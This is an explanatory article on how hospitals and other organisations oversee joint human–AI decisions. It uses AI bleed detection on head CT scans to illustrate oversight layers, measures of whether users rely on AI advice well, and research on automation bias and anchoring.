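# Oversight of joint human–AI decision-making systems

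## What is a joint human–AI decision-making system, and who oversees it?

A joint human–AI decision-making system is a person and an AI system that make decisions together. The AI supplies a score, flag, ranking, draft or recommendation, and the person makes the final choice. Hospitals, child welfare agencies, schools and software firms work this way to some extent. Overseeing such a system means monitoring how good its decisions are and stepping in when they are bad. This is harder than checking software, because the person who is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes has often seen its answer before forming their own view.

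Emergency radiology is a good example. A patient arrives after a fall and has a CT scan of the head, which builds cross-sectional images from X-rays. Software checks the images for bleeding inside the skull and flags suspicious scans in the radiologist's worklist, often marking the region with a coloured overlay. The radiologist looks at the images and the flag, then writes the report that the emergency doctors act on. A missed bleed can delay surgery, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment. Most scans show no bleed. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, confirmed a bleed in 176 of 3,902 emergency head scans (4.5%) at a Stockholm hospital.

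The combined system here is the radiologist, the software and the workflow that joins them. The workflow is part of the definition because it determines whether the software's flag appears before or after the radiologist's first look, whether flagged scans move up the queue, and how many minutes each scan gets. The radiologist is the user, the hospital is the deployer, and the company that built the software is the developer. An overseer is anyone whose assigned job is to monitor the combined system and intervene. An override occurs when the radiologist's report differs from what the software indicated.

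### Advice, automation and approval

The bleed detector is decision support, since its output goes to a person who decides. Under full automation, the output takes effect without anyone deciding. A third arrangement has become common with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The agent prepares an action, such as a refund or a code change, and a person approves or refuses it. That person works mainly from the agent's finished proposal and may need to redo much of the work to judge it, whereas a radiologist has the scan and could write the report without the software.

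People often classify these systems by where the human stands relative to "the loop". In *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg uses "in the loop" for a person who approves AI output and "on the loop" for one who monitors the AI's decisions and can intervene. She lists AI that only supports a human decision as a separate case, though many writers would call that "in the loop" too. "Over the loop" has a less settled meaning, but it usually refers to people who set the limits within which a system runs and review its results later, without following individual decisions.

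One product can fall under several of these labels. An automated insulin pump adjusts the background dose while its owner sleeps, but only recommends the extra dose at mealtimes. The CT software advises on the diagnosis, but acts automatically where a hospital lets it reorder the queue. If it misses a bleed, that patient's scan waits behind the flagged ones, though no one chose to delay it.

Decision support can also become automation in practice. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced an algorithm that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS. The paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and advises deployers whose staff rely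 heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

### Why checking the AI alone is not enough

The Stockholm study tested software on old scans. Its results are detailed enough to show how much a hospital would still not know if it relied on such a test alone, even if it found the software's accuracy acceptable.

The best of the three commercial products found 159 of the 176 bleeds, a sensitivity (the share of real bleeds found) of 90.3%. The on-call radiologists, who read the same scans without any of the software, found 152, or 86.4%. That product caught 17 of the 24 bleeds the radiologists missed, and the counts imply that it missed 10 that they caught.

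Suppose the radiologists had seen the software's flags. If they had accepted every correct flag and otherwise read exactly as before, they would have found 169 bleeds, or 96.0%. Järlevi and colleagues report this joint figure and call it idealised, since it also assumes that radiologists dismiss every false flag. If the radiologists had ignored the flags, they would still have found 152. If they had reported a bleed only when the software agreed, they would have found 142, or 80.7%, fewer than either the radiologists or the software found alone. The share of bleeds found could therefore range from 81% to 96% with the same software and scans, depending on how people used the software's output. An error by the AI reaches the patient through the radiologist's report or a delay in writing it.

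Even when a radiologist corrects the software's error, the error causes delay. One evaluation covered in the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found that median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds when the software raised a false alarm, and by 1 minute 5 seconds when it missed a bleed. Of 65 radiologists surveyed for *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, about a third agreed that the extra time spent on false alerts outweighed the tool's benefits. An accuracy test counts false alarms but doesn't measure how long they delay the other scans waiting to be read.

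Treating the radiologist as an independent check is also a problem. Two checkers protect well when they seldom miss the same thing, but in Stockholm the radiologists and the best software missed seven of the same bleeds, when two or three would be expected if their misses were unrelated. Presumably, bleeds that are hard for radiologists to detect also tend to be hard for software to detect. Those radiologists had not seen the software's flags. When radiologists do see them, automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself, can increase the number of shared errors.

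Influence can also run the other way. In the survey, half the radiologists said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and only two of the 65 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. These are stated attitudes and should probably not be taken literally, since a flag that someone distrusts may still get them to look again. If radiologists did dismiss every flag they disagreed with, the tool would be nearly useless, because it can help them catch a bleed they missed only by contradicting them.

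A model that works in one place may have quite different results in another. Across 45 studies, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* found that sensitivity was 7 to 8% lower in real use than in benchmark tests. Results can also vary with how a hospital uses the model, regardless of its accuracy. Health Imaging, a trade news site, reported that a Dallas medical centre tried a bleed detector in two ways. Pop-up alerts had no effect on how long scans waited, but letting the software reorder the worklist cut the wait from 15.75 to 12.01 minutes. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, a similar tool shortened the delay for inpatients and outpatients but made no statistically significant difference to emergency scans, possibly because they already went to the front. Another hospital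 would need to know how Dallas set up its worklist to judge whether it could expect the same result.

### Where the idea comes from

People who study industrial automation already know about these problems. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described chemical plants and flight decks where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator stood by for emergencies. She observed that designers automated what they could and left the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. One of these was monitoring the automation, but vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators also lose the skills needed to take over if they don't practice them, even though taking over requires more skill than usual.

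Bainbridge's sharpest point is that the plant uses a computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, yet the operator must judge whether it is doing so properly. A person cannot recheck the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge, at some higher level, whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her objection applies only partly to radiology, because radiologists read each scan themselves and often know things about the patient that the software does not. But it applies more strongly as the software comes closer to outperforming its users. She also cites a 1980 experiment in which computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. The reading times above suggest that checking the software adds work for radiologists too.

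In *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of their 1983 paper, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) wanted to study thinking, and to treat the person and the machine as one unit that does it, called a joint cognitive system. Older research on people and machines had kept mainly to the physical and physiological level. Sanderson (2017) explains in *Understanding Cognitive Work* that their later definition includes the tools and rules used in the work, along with the people and intelligent devices. On this view, researchers cannot study the people, the tools and the setting separately and then add up the results.

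In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods applied the idea to the AI programs of the day, which gathered facts from a user and then offered a solution. He argued that this design reduces the user's role to supplying data and filtering out bad answers. He saw this as a double bind, because the user is responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or reject the solution. Some users will reject everything, and others will stop overriding the program because the consequences of a wrong override are too serious. Woods proposed judging a design by the joint performance of person and machine, and pointed to models that treat an alarm and a human as two decision makers in series. In those models, the pair can do better or worse than the alarm alone, depending on how readily the alarm goes off and how busy the person is.

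### Layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), whose framework grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, gives the most developed account of who might oversee the combined human–AI system. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign the oversight to someone. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

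The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer includes the head scan that needs a diagnosis, the software, the radiologist, and the protocols, IT systems and time pressure around them. The oversight layer includes the people who monitor the task layer, their tools (audit logs, dashboards, warnings) and their own organisation. Although the definition refers to overseeing "an AI system", the radiologist is part of the task layer, so the overseers' remit includes the radiologist as well as the software. They may respond to a problem by retraining staff or changing a protocol, without changing the model.

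Gaube and colleagues then divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. Each layer follows the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. In the CT example, this looks roughly as follows.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The reporting radiologist | Senior radiologists, safety team, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators |
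| Monitor | Flags and overlays against the images, for every scan | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, weekly or monthly | Audit findings, adverse event reports, patients' legal claims |
| Assess | Could this patient come to harm? | Does the problem recur, and how widely? | Does use or performance depart from what the regulator approved? |
| Decide | Accept, reject or ignore the flag | Follow the hospital's governance process | Follow formal legal procedure |
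| Intervene | Correct the report, get a second opinion, alert the surgeons | Recalibrate or retrain the model, redesign alerts, restrict or suspend use | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

The framework is slightly inconsistent about the compliance layer. Under its general definition, compliance staff monitor in real time, but in its CT example, which is more believable, they conduct periodic audits and are notified of serious incidents.

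The most important difference between the layers is what the people at each one can and cannot see. The radiologist has the images, so a flag on a perfectly normal structure is usually easy to dismiss. In the Stockholm data, one of the weaker products placed 85 of its 110 false marks on the falx, a fold of membrane between the halves of the brain, or on the large veins nearby. The pattern is obvious once someone counts the marks, but a single radiologist would have seen few of them. None of the products was in clinical use there, and if this one had been, its 85 marks would have been spread over five months and 49 on-call radiologists, an average of fewer than two each. Each radiologist could have correctly overridden the software without learning that it had a systematic fault. Neither a scan that the software has cleared nor one that never reached its server has a flag, so the radiologist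 may also be unable to tell them apart unless the display shows the difference.

The systemic layer works by counting, and it would pick up the falx problem quickly, but it can miss errors that nobody disputes. A log of overrides records only disagreements, so when the software and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the case is logged as routine. The Stockholm hospital has some protection because a board-certified radiologist rereads every scan within a few days, and this second reader caught 16 of the 24 bleeds that the first had missed. A hospital without double reading would learn of such a case only if the patient came back or someone complained. The study could also have missed such errors, because no one re-examined the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three products had called clear. A steady average can also hide a decline on one scanner or in one group of patients.

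Compliance officers and regulators have powers that the others lack, and are well placed to notice a hospital using the software on patients it isn't approved for. But they would struggle to notice that radiologists have begun to skim the scans it hasn't flagged, because the software can still meet all its certified performance figures when that happens.

For these reasons, the framework lets information and requests pass between layers. A radiologist who keeps seeing odd flags can dismiss them and report them to the people who can have the model changed. Whether a busy radiologist files a report depends on how long it takes.

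So far, little evidence supports the framework. Members of the team filled in its template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology. They found design flaws. In the hiring process, for example, two official overseers could each leave the oversight to the other. The team did not measure whether an organisation that follows the framework makes fewer harmful decisions.

### When the user is also the overseer

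User and overseer are roles in this framework, and one person can hold both. The radiologist in the CT example uses the software to reach a diagnosis and also oversees it in real time. Under EU law, an employee who works with an AI system can also be assigned to oversee it.

There are good reasons to have the radiologist who uses the software also oversee it. Nobody else looks at the scan before the report goes out, and few others in the building could read it. Langer and colleagues say an effective overseer needs enough control over the system and its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, and intentions that fit the role. A radiologist with the authority to ignore any flag plainly has the control, but is less certain to meet the other two conditions. Turnaround targets work against careful checking. The radiologist's knowledge of the case also now comes partly from the software under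 review, so a flag that misleads them as a user also misleads them as an overseer, and the hospital has no second person checking the result.

The radiologist also cannot easily oversee their own reliance on the software, because after seeing the flag they have no way to find out what they would have concluded without it. Someone else has to oversee that reliance, such as the senior radiologist who audits decisions in the framework's example. The auditor needs to compare the final report with either the radiologist's impression from before the flag appeared or a later reading by a colleague who never saw the flag.

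## How can one tell whether people rely on AI advice well?

A user relies on AI advice well if they accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. To check this, an auditor needs to know, for each decision, whether the advice was right and whether the user followed it, which gives four possible cases.

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance: the decision is right | Under-reliance: the decision is wrong |
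| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: the decision is wrong | Appropriate reliance: the decision is right, if there are only two options |

Leaving a head scan unflagged counts as advice too, because the software has in effect classed the scan as clear. A radiologist who then misses a bleed on that scan counts as having accepted wrong advice, whether or not the software influenced the radiologist.

### Why agreement rates and trust scores fall short

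The easiest measure is how often users agree with the AI, but it counts accepted advice whether that advice was right or wrong. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) give an example with ten yes-or-no decisions, in which the AI is right seven times and the user accepts seven recommendations. If the user accepts the seven right recommendations, all ten decisions are right. If the user accepts all three wrong recommendations and only four of the right ones, four decisions are right. The agreement rate is 70% in both cases, so a manager learns little from seeing that it matches the AI's accuracy.

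Trust questionnaires measure an attitude rather than behaviour, and people can follow advice from a source they don't trust because they see no better option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a questionnaire on reliance correlated only moderately with how often people followed the AI (r = 0.425), explaining about 18% of the variation. Even a closer correlation would not show that people rely on AI well, since following the AI includes following its mistakes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) found that participants with more trust in an AI were better at taking its right advice and worse at resisting its wrong advice. Both effects were small, but they suggest that a rise in trust could be a good or a bad sign.

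Asking people how well they work with AI doesn't help much either. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out that self-reports measure what people believe about their skill. They also warn against scoring only the finished work, because someone who copies the AI's answer may score as well as a skilled user.

### When the person improves on the AI

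For a task with two options, the four cases lead to a simple formula. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of right advice that the user accepts, and b the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. The final decision is right when the user accepts right advice, which happens in a share p·a of all cases, or rejects wrong advice, which happens in a share (1 − p)(1 − b). So:

accuracy of the pair = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

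The AI alone would score p. The user gains (1 − p)(1 − b) over that score by correcting the AI's errors and loses p(1 − a) by overriding correct advice. The user improves on the AI's score only if the gain exceeds the loss.

Suppose a user accepts 95% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. If the AI is 80% accurate, it gives right advice in 800 of 1,000 cases and wrong advice in 200. The user wrongly rejects 40 of the 800 and corrects 80 of the 200, so the pair is right in 840 cases, or 84%. If the AI is 90% accurate, the user wrongly rejects 45 of 900 and corrects 40 of 100, so the pair is right 89.5% of the time, slightly less than the AI alone. The pair does better than the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy, p, is below about 89%, the point at which (1 − p) × 0.40 equals p × 0.05.

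It is plausible to assume that people accept 60% of wrong advice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% of the time when it came with one.

The example compares the pair only with the AI, but the person alone might do better than both. With more than two options, a user can reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer, so the formula gives the best case. The most doubtful assumption is that a and b stay the same as the AI improves. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI agents and under-relied on less skilled ones. The errors that remain in a better AI may also be harder to spot, which would raise b.

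Signal detection theory, which models how people pick out a signal from noise, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Peh and colleagues use it to model tasks in which people check AI output. The theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong and their general level of suspicion. A user who becomes less suspicious without getting better at spotting errors accepts more advice of both kinds. On the theory's standard assumptions, the user in the example could accept 99% of right advice but would then also accept about 83% of wrong advice. With the 90% accurate AI, the pair would score about 90.8%, so the user would again add a little value. The 89% break-even point therefore applies to one pattern of behaviour, which a user may be able to change.

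If the user cannot tell right advice from wrong, a and b are equal. When the AI is right more often than not, such a user can only lower the expected accuracy. For example, a user who accepts a random 70% of the advice from a 70% accurate AI is right 58% of the time on average.

### Recording the first answer

The four-case table doesn't show whether the AI influenced the decision. If a radiologist would have missed a bleed anyway and the software misses it too, the table counts this as over-reliance, although the software may have had no influence. If a radiologist spots a bleed unaided and then sees the software's flag, the table counts this as appropriate reliance.

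Schemmer and colleagues close this gap by having the person answer first, see the advice and then answer again. They drop the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two shares from the rest:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

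Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues tested them on 200 people recruited online, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted in the text.

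Without highlighting, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and left relative self-reliance almost unchanged at 69.5%. Average trust in the AI differed between the groups by no more than about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, so highlighting would have appeared to have no effect if the researchers had used only a trust questionnaire.

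People kept their right answer 71.9% of the time when the AI was wrong, so they switched to wrong advice the other 28% of the time. They switched to right advice 30% of the time. One would expect such similar rates if people mostly stuck with their first answer, so the results don't really support Schemmer and colleagues' reading of the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants in the group with highlighting switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, so they may have had some ability to tell the difference.

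Evaluators therefore need to consider the two measures together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only highlighted features. That result alone would have favored including examples, but they also reduced relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

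The method also has drawbacks. It excludes cases where the person and the AI agree, so it misses false reassurance, as when a radiologist who is unsure about a scan stops looking because the software hasn't flagged it. Asking for a first answer also changes the task, because people may stick to an answer once they have given it. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this contributed to their low figure for AI reliance. Results from such experiments may not carry over to a workplace where the advice is on the screen from the start.

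Researchers nevertheless use this design often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experimental papers. Participants give a first answer in 20 of them, and ten of the 22 use Schemmer and colleagues' measures. Twenty of the 22 use lay people or online crowd workers as participants, so the figures provide little evidence about radiologists.

### The same accuracy from opposite behaviour

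Schoeffer and colleagues explain why measuring whether final decisions become more accurate isn't enough to tell whether people rely on AI advice well. In one hypothetical example, users work with an AI that is 70% accurate, follow half of its advice at random and get half their decisions right. Two different explanations of the advice each raise their accuracy to 60%. With one, users become far too suspicious and accept only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the other, they accept 90% of the advice and no longer catch any of the AI's errors. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two groups, and both would have done better by following the AI every time.

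A higher overall score for appropriate reliance is not necessarily evidence that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people accepted advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

In a two-option task, the AI's accuracy, the agreement rate and the accuracy of the final decisions are enough to fill in all four cells of the table. The share of cases in which users accepted correct advice is the sum of these three percentages minus 100%, divided by two. The other cells follow by subtraction. Users don't have to record their own answer before seeing the advice, so the method is practical for ordinary work where the correct answers are available.

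Schoeffer and colleagues applied it to an experiment that Liu, Lai and Tan published in 2021. The AI was 67.4% accurate, users in one condition accepted 85.9% of its advice, and 61.5% of the final decisions were right. Users therefore accepted right advice in 57.4% of all cases and wrong advice in 28.5%, and they overrode wrong advice in 4.1% and right advice in 10.0%. They accepted about 85% of the right advice (a) and 87% of the wrong advice (b). Their overrides were no better than random and made the results worse.

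The agreement rate also limits how accurate users' decisions can be. If the AI is 90% accurate, users who reject more than a fifth of its advice cannot beat it, because more than half of their rejections will be wrong. In a short trial, users can also seem helpful by luck. If the AI is right in seven of ten cases and a user accepts seven of its ten recommendations at random, the user's final decisions will be more accurate than the AI's about 18% of the time.

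### Relying too often, or on the wrong cases

The measures so far judge each decision by its outcome. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Accepting advice that is 95% likely to be right is sensible, yet under the four-case table it would count as over-reliance one time in twenty. They also point to a contradiction in earlier studies. When a pair does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. But in several of these studies, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people relied on the AI too much.

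Guo and colleagues compare the user with an ideal, rational decision-maker who sees the case, the user's own answer and the AI's answer. The ideal decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks the likelier one. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as how often someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if it had to match the user's reliance level.

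Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 cases. The AI is right on 60 and the user on the other 40, and each case contains enough information for an ideal decision-maker to tell who is right. Always following the AI would give 60 right answers. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI only in the 60 cases where it is right, and would get all 100 right. The user follows the AI 70 times and gets 70 right. If the ideal decision-maker also had to follow the AI 70 times, it would have to follow it in ten cases where the AI is wrong, and would get 90 right.

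The drop from 100 to 90 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often. The drop from 90 to 70 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the two sources, here 100 − 60 = 40, which gives 25% and 50%. This user would benefit somewhat from following the AI less often, but more from knowing when to follow it.

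The distinction changed the interpretation of some well-known experiments. Bansal and colleagues gave people law school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. When explanations failed to improve the results, the researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown a person and an AI together doing better than the AI alone.

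There is some reason for caution about these results because Guo and colleagues have to estimate what an ideal decision-maker would know. When every case is a different piece of text, their main method in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the correct answers, which sets the benchmark higher than any real user could reach. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and report that their conclusions held. The method also needs the person's own answer and covers only a choice between that answer and the AI's, so it doesn't apply to a doctor who settles on a dose between the two.

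### When the right answer is missing or errors differ in cost

All of these measures require someone to know the right answer, so researchers tend to pick tasks where they know it. They know which hotel reviews are fake, for example, because people were hired to write them. In practice, the answer may not be known for years, as with a prediction of whether a defendant will be arrested again. Experts may disagree about a faint mark on a scan. If a child welfare agency removes a child from home, nobody can observe what would have happened had the child stayed. And questions that call for personal or moral advice may have no single right answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes.

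Checking only disputed cases misses shared errors, just as an override log does, and so makes reliance look better than it is. In the Stockholm study, the radiologists missed seven of the 17 bleeds that the best software missed. Suppose they had been using the software and had read the scans in the same way. If the hospital rechecked only the scans on which they disagreed with the software, it would find just ten of the software's 17 misses, the ones the radiologists had caught. The radiologists would appear to have accepted none of the software's false all-clears, when they had accepted seven of the 17, or 41%. A hospital therefore also has to recheck at least a sample of the cases where the radiologists and the software agreed.

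Accuracy also weights all errors equally. In the Stockholm study, 4.5% of scans showed a bleed, so a reader who called every scan clear would be 95.5% accurate. Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 scans. One misses five bleeds and raises ten false alarms, for an accuracy of 98.5%. The other misses two bleeds and raises twenty false alarms, for an accuracy of 97.8%. If a missed bleed is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the second radiologist does about half as much harm as the first.

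Schoeffer and colleagues suggest scores that give different weights to accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. That helps when one of these errors is more harmful than the other. In radiology, the harm depends instead on whether the error is a missed bleed or a false alarm, and accepting a false all-clear and rejecting a correct flag both lead to a missed bleed. A hospital would do better to calculate a and b separately for flagged and unflagged scans, and then weigh the missed bleeds against the false alarms. Guo and colleagues' method can handle this directly because it scores decisions by their payoff, which can differ for each kind of error, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms a missed bleed is worth.

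## Why do people follow wrong AI advice, and when do they reject right advice?

People who follow wrong automated advice make errors of commission or omission. An error of commission means acting on a wrong output, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because the software flagged a normal vein. An error of omission means missing something because the automation gave no warning, as when a radiologist overlooks a bleed that the software didn't flag.

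In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people used automated aids in simulated flights. Participants missed events that the aid failed to announce, and some followed its instructions even when the cockpit instruments contradicted them. Mosier and Skitka called this automation bias and explained it as a mental shortcut. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many of these errors as people working alone.

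In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) emphasized the role of attention. They argued that people with several tasks shift their attention from the automated ones to those they must do themselves. They concluded that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

An eye-tracking study of breast screening fits the attention account. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), reports that ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, even though the screen showed them no false information. The readers also looked at those images less, with fewer and shorter fixations, according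 to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The study had only ten readers, and the researchers had filled the test set with AI errors.

### The effort of checking and a good record

Checking a reliable system's output takes time and usually finds no error. The best product in the Stockholm study missed 17 bleeds in 3,902 head scans, so a radiologist using it would read about 230 scans for every bleed it missed. A radiologist who starts to look less closely at unflagged scans may be responding sensibly to that record, but the harm from a missed bleed falls on the patient. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

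Some advice is also much harder to check than other advice. A radiologist can inspect a flagged region of a scan in seconds, but a language model gives its diagnosis as a fluent conclusion, and Sánchez points out that checking it takes much the same reasoning as diagnosing the patient independently. Nobody has tested directly whether this difficulty explains why people follow such advice, but a randomised trial shows that wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors who know about the model's weaknesses.

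*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors could see the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

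Blinded graders scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% for doctors with the original recommendations and 73.3% for those with the altered ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, although the altered recommendations contained errors in only three. If those errors didn't lower scores on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from the errors.

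*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. It had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on the BI-RADS scale, the standard measure of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was produced by an AI, but the researchers had simulated the AI. They deliberately made the first ten suggestions correct to give the system a good record, then made twelve of the next 40 wrong.

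| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap in the first row, between 80% accuracy with right suggestions and 20% with wrong ones, combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so nobody knows how they would have rated the same images alone. Right suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, since radiologists often disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories. The effect of the ten good suggestions at the start can't be isolated either, because every radiologist saw them.

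Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on a score for how far such suggestions pulled their ratings, compared with 1.2 for very experienced radiologists. One plausible reason is that a junior doctor who dismisses a high suggestion risks missing a cancer, while one who accepts it risks only an unnecessary follow-up.

### Moving partway towards the advice

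With a numerical estimate, a person can reject the AI's answer and still end up wrong because of it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a figure one has been shown. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, the AI says 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the pathologist's first estimate was right, the revised estimate wrongly places the sample above that threshold, and the laboratory may run a test that misses a mutation because the sample contains too little tumour.

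Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the tumour cell percentage in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's prediction. The AI was a real model that was accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the rest, partly because the images came from sources it had not been trained on. In each round, the experts had limited time for half of the images.

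The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in 38 of the 560 AI-aided answers (7%), the expert's estimate moved from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's prediction also was. Earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6 to 11%. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had almost as much influence as the expert's own first estimate.

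That much influence may be reasonable. When two independent estimates are about equally good, averaging them is usually the best policy, but people tend to give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about 30% of the way towards it. The averaging that produced the 38 reversals probably also produced much of the overall improvement. Some of the reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because pathologists' estimates of tumour cells are known to vary widely. No group repeated the task without the AI, so we can't tell how many reversals would have happened anyway.

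Under time pressure, the experts gave the AI more weight. Reversals were no more frequent, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth. The extra reliance also seems to have helped the experts, because the AI reduced the loss of accuracy from hurrying. Results from older experiments conflict on whether people rely on automation more or less under time pressure. The answer probably depends on whether checking the advice takes longer than doing the task.

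Experts who had longer careers or had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A manager therefore shouldn't take a pathologist's confidence in an AI-aided answer as a sign that the pathologist has checked it.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

People may also follow an AI because they see it as more authoritative than a colleague. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same wrong advice and changing only its supposed source.

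In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a student's exercise. Each teacher saw the exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. The proposed mark was either too harsh, with four correct answers and a fair mark of 8, or too lenient, with one correct answer and a fair mark of 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one, so a teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off.

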